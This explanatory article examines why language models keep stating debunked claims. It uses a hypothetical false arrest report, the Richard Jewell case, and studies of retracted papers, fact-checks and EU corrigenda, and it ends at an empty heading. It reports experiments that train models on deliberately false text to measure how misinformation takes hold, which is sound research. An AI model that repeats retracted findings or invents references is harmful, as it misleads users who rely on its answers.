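# Debunked claims that stay in trained language models

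## What does it mean for a debunked claim to stay in a model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns most of what it can state about the world, including errors, from a very large body of training text that its developer collects up to a certain date. Some of those errors are debunked claims, which sources reported as true and later retracted, corrected or showed to be false. If the training text contains such a claim but little or nothing correcting it, the trained model may go on stating the claim as fact for as long as people use the model.

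The problem is easy to see in science. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) describe a conflict between fixed training text and scientific knowledge that researchers keep correcting. One of their examples is "bixonimania", a fabricated disease that models treated as real. The same problem occurs with news reports.

On day 0, a news site falsely reports that police have arrested K., a port official, for fraud. Within a week, 400 web pages repeat the report. On day 9, the site retracts it, and 40 pages carry the retraction.

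### How a claim gets into the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. They start out random. For each stretch of text, the training program has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is near zero when p is close to 1 and very large when p is close to 0. After each batch of text, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

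Developers repeat this step over huge amounts of text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training text totaled more than 10 trillion tokens. It included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawlers gathered from about March 2013 to May 2026. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from this first stage of training, called pretraining. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and answer questions.

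Training doesn't check whether a page is true. The penalty falls when the model predicts the story of K.'s arrest well, and it would fall by the same amount if the story were accurate. Training on the story makes many small changes across the weights, which together make "arrested for fraud" a likely continuation of K.'s name, but it doesn't store the story as a record with its publisher and date. *Facts in Stats* (2025) recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Each time a fact appeared, its probability rose a little, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

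Repetition therefore matters a lot. In tests with small models of 360 million weights, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about fictional facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. K.'s 400 false pages fall past the steep part of that curve, and the 40 retractions fall near the bottom. These figures come from one small model size and are not a general threshold. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed facts through the whole of pretraining, found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, so K.'s obscurity does not prevent a model from learning the false claim.

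The number of pages that repeat a claim can also differ from the number of times a model sees it in training. OpenAI lists deduplication, the removal of repeated text, among the steps it applies to public datasets before training. If K.'s 400 pages are copies of a single agency report, deduplication may cut them to a handful. If 400 writers have retold the story in their own words, most of the pages will survive, and the variety makes the claim easier for the model to use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The models trained on the repeated sentence often gave only roughly correct answers, and scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or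 4 points.

### Why a correction does not reach a finished model

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Developers publish it as a single date, but the cutoff is not sharp. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's cutoff, although OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as August. The two dates can also be the same, as on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which gives June 2026 for both. Where the dates differ, a retraction published between them may appear in the training data too rarely for the model to learn it.

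A model's weights stay the same once training ends. Anthropic tells developers that it does not update the weights of an existing model, and that an updated version gets a new name. So when the news site retracts its story on day 9, the retraction does not change any finished model. A user can paste the retraction into a conversation, and the model can then work from that text, but the next user starts from the same weights. If a chatbot later seems to have learned of the correction, the company has probably switched it to a newer model, or the chatbot has searched the web.

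### Three errors that look alike

False sentences about K. look the same to a user, but they can have three different origins, and the origin determines how a developer can detect the error and what would count as repairing it. An outdated fact was true when the training text was written but no longer is. An invented claim, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that the model produces although no source made it. Some invented claims about living people have led to lawsuits.

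| | Debunked claim | Outdated fact | Invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Police arrested K. for fraud" | "K. works at the port", after K. has left | "K. studied law in Rotterdam" |
| Was it ever true? | No | Yes | No |
| Did a source make it? | Yes, 400 pages did | Yes | No |
| What exposes it | A list of retractions and corrections | A dated record of what changed and when | A search that finds no source; answers that vary between attempts |
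| What a repair must do | Withdraw the claim for every date | Supply the new fact and keep the old one as history | Get the model to look the matter up or admit that it does not know |

The tests catch different errors. A search for sources will expose the invented law degree, because no source mentions it, but will seem to confirm the false arrest, because 400 pages repeat it. Asking the same question ten times may also expose the law degree, if the model names a different city each time, but is unlikely to expose a false report that the model has learned well. Repairing the wrong kind of error does further damage. If a developer treated the arrest as an outdated fact, the model would then state that police arrested K. and later released K.

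Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, measured how far outdated facts and invented claims differ inside a model. They asked six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners, and checked each answer against a dated list of everyone who had held the post. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, one model named Tuchel, a former coach. For the club NK Lokomotiva it named Bilić, who is not on the club's list. The team also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. A filter that rejected high-entropy answers still let 55% of the outdated answers through, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A simple classifier that read the models'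 internal activity did much better, distinguishing outdated from invented answers with a score of 0.89 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study did not cover debunked claims, and none of its categories fit them. If newspapers had wrongly reported that someone had taken over as coach, a model that gave that name would be repeating its sources. But the name would not be on the list of real coaches, so the study's rules would classify the answer as an invention. The same team's detector for outdated facts looks for facts that have changed since the model's cutoff. In K.'s case the truth never changed, so there is no evident reason why the detector would flag the claim. Debunked claims therefore need a separate test. Its basic measure is the assertion rate, the share of tested debunked claims that a model states or relies on as true.

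### What a model may hold about K.

How K. fares depends on when the cutoff falls and on what people write afterwards.

Suppose a model's training data ends on day 8, after the report has been repeated many times but before it is retracted. The model learns the false story the same way it learns a true story from that week. If a user asks whether it is sure, the model may hedge, as many models do about accusations, but it has no retraction to recall.

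If the cutoff falls some months later, the training data contain both accounts, with 400 pages saying the arrest happened and 40 saying it didn't. In a simplified calculation, the model makes one prediction per page, whether the arrest happened, and gives "yes" a probability of p. The total penalty is −400 log p − 40 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 400/440, or about 0.91. A model that always outputs its most likely answer would then assert the arrest every time. Real training is more complicated because pages differ in wording, deduplication removes some of them, and the model predicts from context. The model can hold both accounts, so a question that mentions a retraction may bring out the denial, while a plain question about K. brings out the original claim.

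A correction can also become better known than the claim. If K.'s treatment became a scandal in its own right, and 2,000 new pages told the story of the official whom the press wrongly accused, the same calculation would give 400/2,440, or about 0.16. The most likely answer would then be that there was no arrest, even though the old pages had not changed.

### Richard Jewell

Richard Jewell's case is a well-known example of this last outcome. On 27 July 1996, a pipe bomb exploded in Centennial Olympic Park in Atlanta during the Summer Olympics. Jewell, a security guard, had noticed the knapsack that held it, alerted the police and helped to move people away. The press first treated him as a hero. Three days after the bombing, as the Roanoke Times reported in *Bomb Suspect Cleared* (1996), the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* quoted anonymous sources who called him a prime suspect. FBI agents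 searched his home, and reporters besieged it. Prosecutors never charged him, and on 26 October they cleared him.

The first correction was cautious. In a letter to Jewell's lawyer, the prosecutor said that Jewell was not a target of the investigation, "barring any newly discovered evidence". Investigators had not publicly named anyone else. If a language model had existed with a training cutoff at the end of October 1996, it would have been trained on three months of coverage that cast suspicion on Jewell and a few days that cautiously cleared him, much like the 400 pages and the 40. The stronger correction took years. The FBI put Eric Rudolph on its list of most wanted fugitives in May 1998, as the ABA Journal recounts, and he pleaded guilty to the bombing in April 2005.

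Since then, the false accusation has itself become the main story. Clint Eastwood made a film about it in 2019, and Morris and Honig (2026) titled their NPR piece for the thirtieth anniversary *He was falsely accused in the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing*. The Clinton Library's short summary of the attack mentions that the FBI at first considered Jewell a suspect, but it also credits him with saving lives and names Rudolph as the man the courts sentenced. Pages like these outnumber the old reports, and they put the accusation and its correction side by side, whereas K.'s 400 pages contain only the accusation. A model can hardly learn about the accusation against Jewell without also learning the correction, so a current model will probably get his case right.

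Jewell's case also shows that a claim's wording can determine whether it is debunked or outdated. "Jewell planted the bomb" is a debunked claim because it was never true, while "The FBI suspects Jewell" is an outdated fact because it was true in August 1996. The Georgia Court of Appeals relied on much the same distinction in 2011, when it rejected the libel claim against the *Journal-Constitution* because the articles had been substantially true at the time. Anyone who tests a model on such a case has to decide which of the two sentences to test.

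Few people whom the press wrongly accuses have a film made about them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained finished models further on newer text, the strongest predictor of whether a model learned updated knowledge about a person or place was how often that person or place appeared in the training text. Models learned little or nothing new about those rarely mentioned, and they never learned some updates. The model's information about K. will probably need deliberate repair.

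### The possible repairs

Knowledge editing changes a small, chosen part of the weights, here the part that links K. to an arrest. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the claim while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many machine-written documents in which the corrected account is presented as true. Retrieval grounding has the model look up documents and base its answer on them, without changing the weights. A recency signal, such as a date in the training text, indicates which of two accounts is newer. Continued pretraining resumes the model's general training on newer text, which may include more of the correction. Full retraining starts again from random weights with a newer collection of text.

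## How often do models repeat claims that were withdrawn?

Whether a developer needs these repairs depends on how often finished models state debunked claims, and no general figure exists. Most measurements cover scientific claims, because databases of journal retraction notices give researchers a ready list to test. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

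The tests also differ in what they measure. Some measure the assertion rate by asking a model whether the withdrawn finding is true. Others check whether the model identifies a paper as retracted, either when asked directly or during another task about the paper. A model can fail to mention a retraction without asserting the finding. For example, a model that has learned nothing about the retraction of a paper on green coffee extract and obesity may still answer, based on other studies, that the extract does not work. A model may also identify a paper as retracted when given its title but repeat the finding when the question omits the title.

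### Asking whether the finding is true

The most direct test is the smaller of two experiments by Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* They took retracted papers that had drawn a lot of press and social media attention and wrote a main finding of each as a plain statement, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or breaches of ethics, since those retractions do not cast doubt on the findings. They then asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model working without web search, whether each of the 61 resulting statements was true, repeating each question ten times.

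Mike Thelwall and a second reader independently sorted the 610 answers into categories. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.598 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Thelwall settled the differences.

| What the model answered about the statement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True or probably true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
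| Controversial | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not established as true | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

The first three rows add up to 66%, so the model answered positively about two thirds of the time. The share falls to 53% if "partly true" does not count as an assertion, and to 44% if only a clear yes counts. The model called 12 of the 61 statements (20%) true all ten times and 38 (62%) true at least once, so two people asking the same question could get different answers.

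A retracted finding may still be true, and other research may support it, but at least one of the 61 was certainly false. It claimed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery. The journal retracted the paper in 2012, more than ten years before the model's training cutoff of October 2023, and the model still affirmed the claim. Only three of the 61 retractions came after the cutoff, so late retractions explain little of the overall result.

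The model did much better on some health topics. It did not endorse five of the statements in any of its ten answers, and three of those statements were about COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model either had been trained on a lot of text about those subjects or had special safeguards for them.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of findings from sound papers, so the results don't show how often the model answers yes to any plausible scientific statement. If it does so for most of them, the two-thirds figure partly measures that tendency rather than what the model learned from the retracted papers. Users would be misled either way, but the remedy would differ, because removing 61 claims from the weights would not fix a general tendency to answer yes.

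### Failing to mention a retraction

In their larger experiment, Thelwall and colleagues gave the same model the titles and abstracts of 217 papers and asked it to grade their quality on the scale the UK uses to assess university research, from one star to four ("world leading"). About two thirds of the papers had retraction notices. Most of the rest had been corrected or replaced, or carried a publisher's warning. The model graded each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three and four stars.

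The prompt did not ask about retractions, so the model may have graded only the text it was given and ignored anything else it had learned. It could take a retraction into account when the text included one. For two other papers, the team mistakenly pasted in a retraction notice instead of the abstract, and those papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the lowest possible grade.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models recognized 161 papers from the same collection as retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the knowledge cutoff of any model he tested. He ran the models offline, using open ones, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognized 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognized 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized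 19 (12%). These were famous retractions, so the rate for less famous ones is probably lower.

The prompt's instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have lowered these figures, because a model could follow it without drawing on what it had learned. Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text. All three models identified the same 14 papers, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5, so the right answers were not lucky guesses. The models were much less reliable when explaining their answers. They usually gave partly or completely wrong reasons for the retraction, and when they gave a volume number, it was almost always wrong. They seem to have learned that something was wrong with certain papers without learning what it was.

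### Sound papers that models call retracted

A model that called every paper retracted would identify every retraction, so these tests also need papers that were not retracted. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 papers from eight journals. With the full text of the paper in the prompt, the models gave about 49,000 usable answers, and 55 of them (0.11%) wrongly stated that a journal had retracted the paper. Another 46,968 replies contained no answer or did not follow the required format, so the true rate could be somewhat different. Some of the 55 included elaborate invented details. One contained a complete retraction notice for a mathematics paper, citing plagiarism by the researchers.

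Konradin Metze and colleagues found far more false alarms when they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones journals had retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the list included the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and his 50 most cited unretracted papers. The other 32 were by people who share his surname and first initial. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other people.

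On those averages, a chatbot would correctly flag at most 25 papers and wrongly flag about ten, so more than a quarter of its warnings would be false. The gap between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the chatbots flagged papers partly because of Boldt's reputation. Outside science too, a model that associates a person's name with wrongdoing in general may treat things the person did properly as wrongdoing.

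The setup explains some of the difference from Thelwall's very low rate. Asking which papers on a list are retracted implies that some are, and more than a third of the papers on this list were sound but written by a man notorious for unsound work. It is also unclear whether the chatbots were searching the web, as many now do by default, so the result may not reflect what is stored in their weights. When the team queried seven of the chatbots again three months later, some replies were vaguer, such as those describing papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considered such answers useless in practice.

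### Answers that draw on retracted papers

People usually ask chatbots about a subject rather than whether a paper has been retracted, and the model may draw on a retracted paper to answer. To test this, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm*, asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on the content of 21 retracted papers on cancer imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. With 21 papers, a change in two or three answers would alter the rate considerably.

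Several of the same researchers then ran a larger version. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots "Which study concludes that...?", followed by each paper's conclusion. Naming the retracted paper is the right answer to such a question, so the error is failing to mention the retraction. ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 46 of them. xAI's Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 32. Users therefore received a retracted paper with no warning for about 30% of the questions with ChatGPT and 40% with Grok 3.

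DeepSeek V3 used a retracted paper only once, the fewest of the three chatbots, but it had little chance to cite the real papers because it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. Ranking the chatbots only by how often they cited retracted work would therefore put the least reliable one first. When Yao and colleagues repeated the test with 20 sound papers, none of the chatbots wrongly called one retracted, but DeepSeek invented references for all 20.

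The researchers used the chatbots as ordinary users would and did not control web access. ChatGPT linked to the right articles for half of the 20 sound papers, which suggests that it searched the web at least some of the time. Searching does not reliably prevent the error. When MIT Technology Review put questions based on Gu's 21 papers to tools that search the scientific literature, one of them, Consensus, cited 18 of the papers without noting the retractions.

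### Medical conclusions that went out of date

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) covers outdated facts, so its figures should not be added to those for retracted papers. It uses reviews of medical evidence that the Cochrane Collaboration updates as new trials appear, and identifies 512 questions on which a later review reached a different verdict from an earlier one. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence supported a small benefit. The 2011 verdict was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, so nobody needed to retract it.

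Eight models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" without any documents to consult. They gave the older verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. These rates alone don't show a serious problem, because picking one of the three options at random would give the older verdict 33% of the time. Always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the older verdict on 237 of the 512 questions.

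Vladika and colleagues scored each model's answers against both the older verdicts and the latest ones. Six of the eight models scored better against the older verdicts, but by less than five points out of 100. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points better against the latest verdicts. These results are weak evidence that the models' answers favor the older conclusions.

The study's analysis of training text is more useful for this question. One of the models, OLMo 2, was trained on a collection that anyone can search, and the titles of older reviews appeared in it more often than the titles of recent ones. Older work has had more time to spread through the web. A retracted paper has likewise had more time to spread than its retraction notice, because the notice is published later.

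### News reports, suspects and an invented disease

There is much less evidence on people and events than on science. The largest offline test of political claims is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or answer that they did not have enough information. Without web search or supplied fact-checks, they matched PolitiFact's rating about 20% to 42% of the time.

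The wrong answers, 58% to 80% of the total, include some that did not repeat a false claim, such as rating a "False" statement "Mostly false". The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model asserts false claims. A small version of Llama 3.2 had the lowest overall score because it treated nearly every statement as doubtful. Its detailed results imply that it rated about 70% of all the statements "Mostly false", and it recognized almost none of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, rated PolitiFact statements only as true or false and agreed with the fact-checkers nearly 70% of the time.

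*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a small test with a single false news story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offenses, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Most of the requests did not mention arson.

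After training on unrelated text, the model asserted the arrests in one of 36 answers. The story and its correction had been online for years, so the model's original training data probably included both. After training on the false posts, it asserted the arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 after training on the corrected versions. A test of one claim on one family of models cannot establish a rate for news, but the result fits what Richard Jewell's case suggests about false stories whose corrections became well known. It gives little reason to expect the same for someone like K., whose correction few people repeated.

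There appears to be no published offline test of whether models repeat accusations against people whom the press wrongly named as suspects. Such a test would need questions about each real accused person, and would need to separate people whose clearance became well known from those whose clearance was hardly reported.

The best-known chatbot answers about bixonimania, a made-up disease, probably did not come from the models' weights, although the case is often cited as proof that models absorb false claims. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team began circulating the disease in early 2024, publishing two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and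 at least one of the papers included an explicit statement that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit.

A few months is very little time for a new claim to pass through data collection, training and release. The version of ChatGPT 4o-mini that Thelwall and colleagues tested came out in July 2024, but its training data stopped in October 2023, before bixonimania was invented. The chatbots had most likely found the preprints through web search. In some cases, users had also asked about bixonimania by name, which can lead a model to treat it as real. Smithsonian magazine doesn't describe any test with web search switched off.

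The false claim spread into the scientific literature, where later models could learn it. *Retraction* (2026), a journal's notice, withdrew a paper by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra on dark skin around the eyes because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. But the hoax is now much better known than the original preprints and has its own Wikipedia page, so a model trained in 2026 has probably seen many more pages that expose bixonimania as a hoax than present it as real.

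### Newer models

None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The eight models in the Cochrane study were released between August 2023 and January 2025, and the versions of ChatGPT that Thelwall, Gu and their colleagues tested date from 2024. The few results for later models are not reassuring. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, ChatGPT 5 did best of nine free tools, handling 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. Paul and colleagues show a confident answer in which the open model OLMo-3-7B does not properly account for a retraction.

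Newer models might do better on the same lists of papers simply because their later training data includes more of the retraction notices. But ChatGPT 4o-mini affirmed the cheetah paper's claim more than a decade after the paper was withdrawn, so time alone does not ensure that a model stops repeating a claim. A later cutoff also brings in recent papers that journals have not yet retracted, and a fair test of a new model would need to include those papers once they are retracted.

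## Why does a published correction fail to replace the claim?

A correction can change what a model learns only if it is in the training text, and often it isn't. Many publishers issue corrections as separate documents and leave the original as it was. When the European Union finds a mistake in a law it has published, it issues a notice, called a corrigendum, with the right wording, but the faulty version stays available. A program that downloads the law will collect the mistake without the correction unless someone has set it to fetch the notices too.

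### Errors that training datasets still hold

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for such errors in four public datasets that developers use to train language models. Gracia took the errors from EU corrigenda, confirmed errata for Internet technical standards, and a database of retracted scientific papers.

| Dataset | What Gracia searched for | What the search found |
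|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU legal texts) | 2,082 corrected mistakes in EU acts | 1,989 still in their wrong form (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (web pages in Italian and French) | 1,764 corrected mistakes in EU acts | At least 124 copied (7.0%) |
| A sample of FineWeb (web pages in English) | 2,321 confirmed mistakes in Internet standards | At least 60 copied (2.6%) |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 present |

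The legal dataset does so badly because it holds EU acts as first published. A check of 337,204 of its documents found no corrigenda. The 95.5% figure covers only mistakes that a text search could test, and many of those are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a number, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Excluding changes of scope, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. In one serious mistake, the French text of a directive still in force gives the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year instead of two.

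The mistakes also spread beyond official sites. Of the 124 errors in EU acts found on the web, 113 were on sites outside the EU's own. The figure of 60 cases for Internet standards is less secure. It counts pages collected more than a month after someone reported the mistake, and a stricter rule based on the last update to each erratum leaves two cases.

About a third of the retracted papers on the list were in peS2o, including nearly half of those in health and biology. For 79% of the papers Gracia checked (115 of 145), nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. A model trained on this text would have no more information about those retractions than a model with a cutoff on day 8 would have about K.'s. Some of the findings may still be true, since the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results in only 27% of cases and fabricated or falsified data in 7%. Other notices cite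 reasons such as plagiarism.

Researchers also keep citing retracted work, which adds new text that repeats its claims. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 212 had at least one citation from work published a year or more after the retraction. Most had very few of these late citations, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210.

### What models answered about the corrected passages

Gracia then tested five models, from a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to Qwen3 with 235 billion. Each of the 59 test questions had one answer under the published text and another under the corrected text, and the models answered without access to any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the published text, 70 matched the corrected text and 168 matched neither. Only one answer stated that the model did not know.

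The models gave the wrong version in 19% of all answers, and in 45% of the answers that committed to either the wrong or the corrected version. For example, all five models answered that a certain test on plastics that touch food is optional. The test was optional in the regulation as first published, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

The 45% figure is close to chance, and the test had no comparison questions about passages that nobody had corrected. Another experiment suggests that the models were guessing. Gracia showed them both wordings side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia swapped the order, they chose the same wording for only 44 of 236 pairs.

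Labels changed the results almost completely. When each passage carried its date and a tag identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose the corrected wording 99% to 100% of the time. The small Mistral model did so 65% of the time. The task was easy because the tag nearly reveals the answer. The tags were also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what similar tags would do in training text.

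The study also does not show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia compared a model trained on a large legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from, and predicted that the legal model would prefer the wrong wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

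There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the questions, classified the corrections and judged the answers. A law student reviewed the published legal examples and six of the answers, but no person checked the rest. Gracia had planned to have a lawyer review how serious the corrections were, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both could see Claude's classifications. Six quality checks failed, including the first check of the search rule behind the 95.5% figure. Gracia changed the rule, which then passed on a new sample. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the problem as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells into the market for business knowledge tools.

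Gracia registered the plans in advance and published the failures along with the data, so other researchers can check the dataset counts. Those counts are the strongest part of the study, and they show that corrections are often missing from training text. The answer test provides much less evidence about how the missing corrections affect what models do.

### How 400 reports outweigh 40 retractions

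Even when a correction reaches the training text, the model also learns from the pages that repeat the claim. With 400 pages reporting K.'s arrest and 40 retracting it, the simple calculation gave the arrest a probability of 0.91.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the arrest. Each false page pushes p up with a force proportional to 1 − p, and each retraction pushes it down with a force proportional to p. (These forces are the slopes of the two penalties with respect to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).) If p starts at 0.5, the false pages push up with a total force of 400 × 0.5 = 200 and the retractions push down with 40 × 0.5 = 20, so p rises. As it rises, the model predicts the false pages better and the retractions worse, so the upward force weakens and the downward force grows. The two forces balance when 400(1 − p) = 40p, which gives the same value of about 0.91.

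At that point one retraction has ten times the effect of one false page, but there are ten times as many false pages. Another 40 retractions would lower p only to 400/480, or about 0.83. Lowering it to 0.5 would take as many retractions as there are false pages.

The calculation assumes that nothing in the surrounding text helps the model predict which account comes next. Real retractions often start with a heading such as "Correction", or refer to "an earlier version of this article". A model can reduce its penalty on both kinds of page by predicting the denial after those words and the arrest everywhere else. In the extreme case, it gives the arrest a probability close to 1 on an ordinary page, instead of 0.91. Clear labels help human readers, but they may also limit what the model learns from a correction to text that looks like a correction.

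A human editor who found both the claim and its correction would compare them, but a model has little chance to do so during training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models often see one document at a time, and rarely several on the same subject. To detect that a page contradicts an earlier one, the model has to rely on information already stored in its weights, which keep no clean record of where each piece came from.

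### Corrections that repeat the claim

A retraction usually has to repeat the claim it retracts: "We reported that police had arrested K. for fraud. They had not." Training on the first sentence strengthens the link between K.'s name and the arrest, as training on the original report did. If 400 pages carry the report and 40 carry retractions like this one, all 440 contain the link and only 40 contain the denial. A user who types "Police arrested K. for" will probably see "fraud", because none of the pages ends that sentence differently.

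Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that links between words that often appear together can override the right answer. They counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the open model GPT-J, and compared the counts with the model's mistakes. GPT-J's answer for the owner of Bell Labs was Google, but the right answer is Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 of the Pile's documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of the model's mistakes, the wrong answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right one.

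This work counted words, not claims, though later papers cite it as evidence that models settle conflicts by how often each competing claim appears. Possibly none of the Google documents said that Google owned Bell Labs. This makes the result more worrying for corrections, because a page denying K.'s arrest would add to the count for "K." and "arrest" just as the false report did. The finding is also a correlation, and it leaves 62% of the mistakes unexplained.

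The link between frequency and recall is well established for true facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through training in several languages and found that it was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact appeared often in the training text. This pattern emerged early and grew stronger as training continued. Frequent repetition favors false claims as much as true ones.

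### Changing the share of false text

A more direct test of the frequency calculation is to vary the proportion of false text and see how the answers change. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this through continued pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion weights, on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums and other kinds of text.

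When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% or more, the rate passed 55% in every model and reached about 64% in the largest. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results show that this is too high for the lower end.)

These rates are closer to the frequency calculation than they first appear, because 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. Of the remaining answers, roughly a tenth gave the false version when it made up a tenth of the text, and a little over 40% did when it made up half. The small shortfall at 50% may reflect what the models had learned before the experiment.

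A model's preference between two answers would stay the same through long stretches of training and then flip quickly. Models trained only on false passages began to shift visibly after about 1,000 steps. Early on, they could also make up reasons for their new answers, such as that helium has four protons, so they were doing more than repeating a phrase. Later, the reasons broke down into repetition, but the wrong answers remained.

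The experiment's text dealt only with the 52 facts, whereas a developer's new data would cover millions of subjects and mention most of them rarely. The experiment also tested whether falsehoods can displace well-known truths, while a correction has to replace a falsehood with the truth. If the same pattern holds in that direction, corrections that make up a tenth of the new text about a claim will change few answers. K.'s case may be harder still, because if the false report was the first text about K. in a model's training, the model has no earlier, accurate knowledge of K. to revert to.

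### Errors that agree with one another

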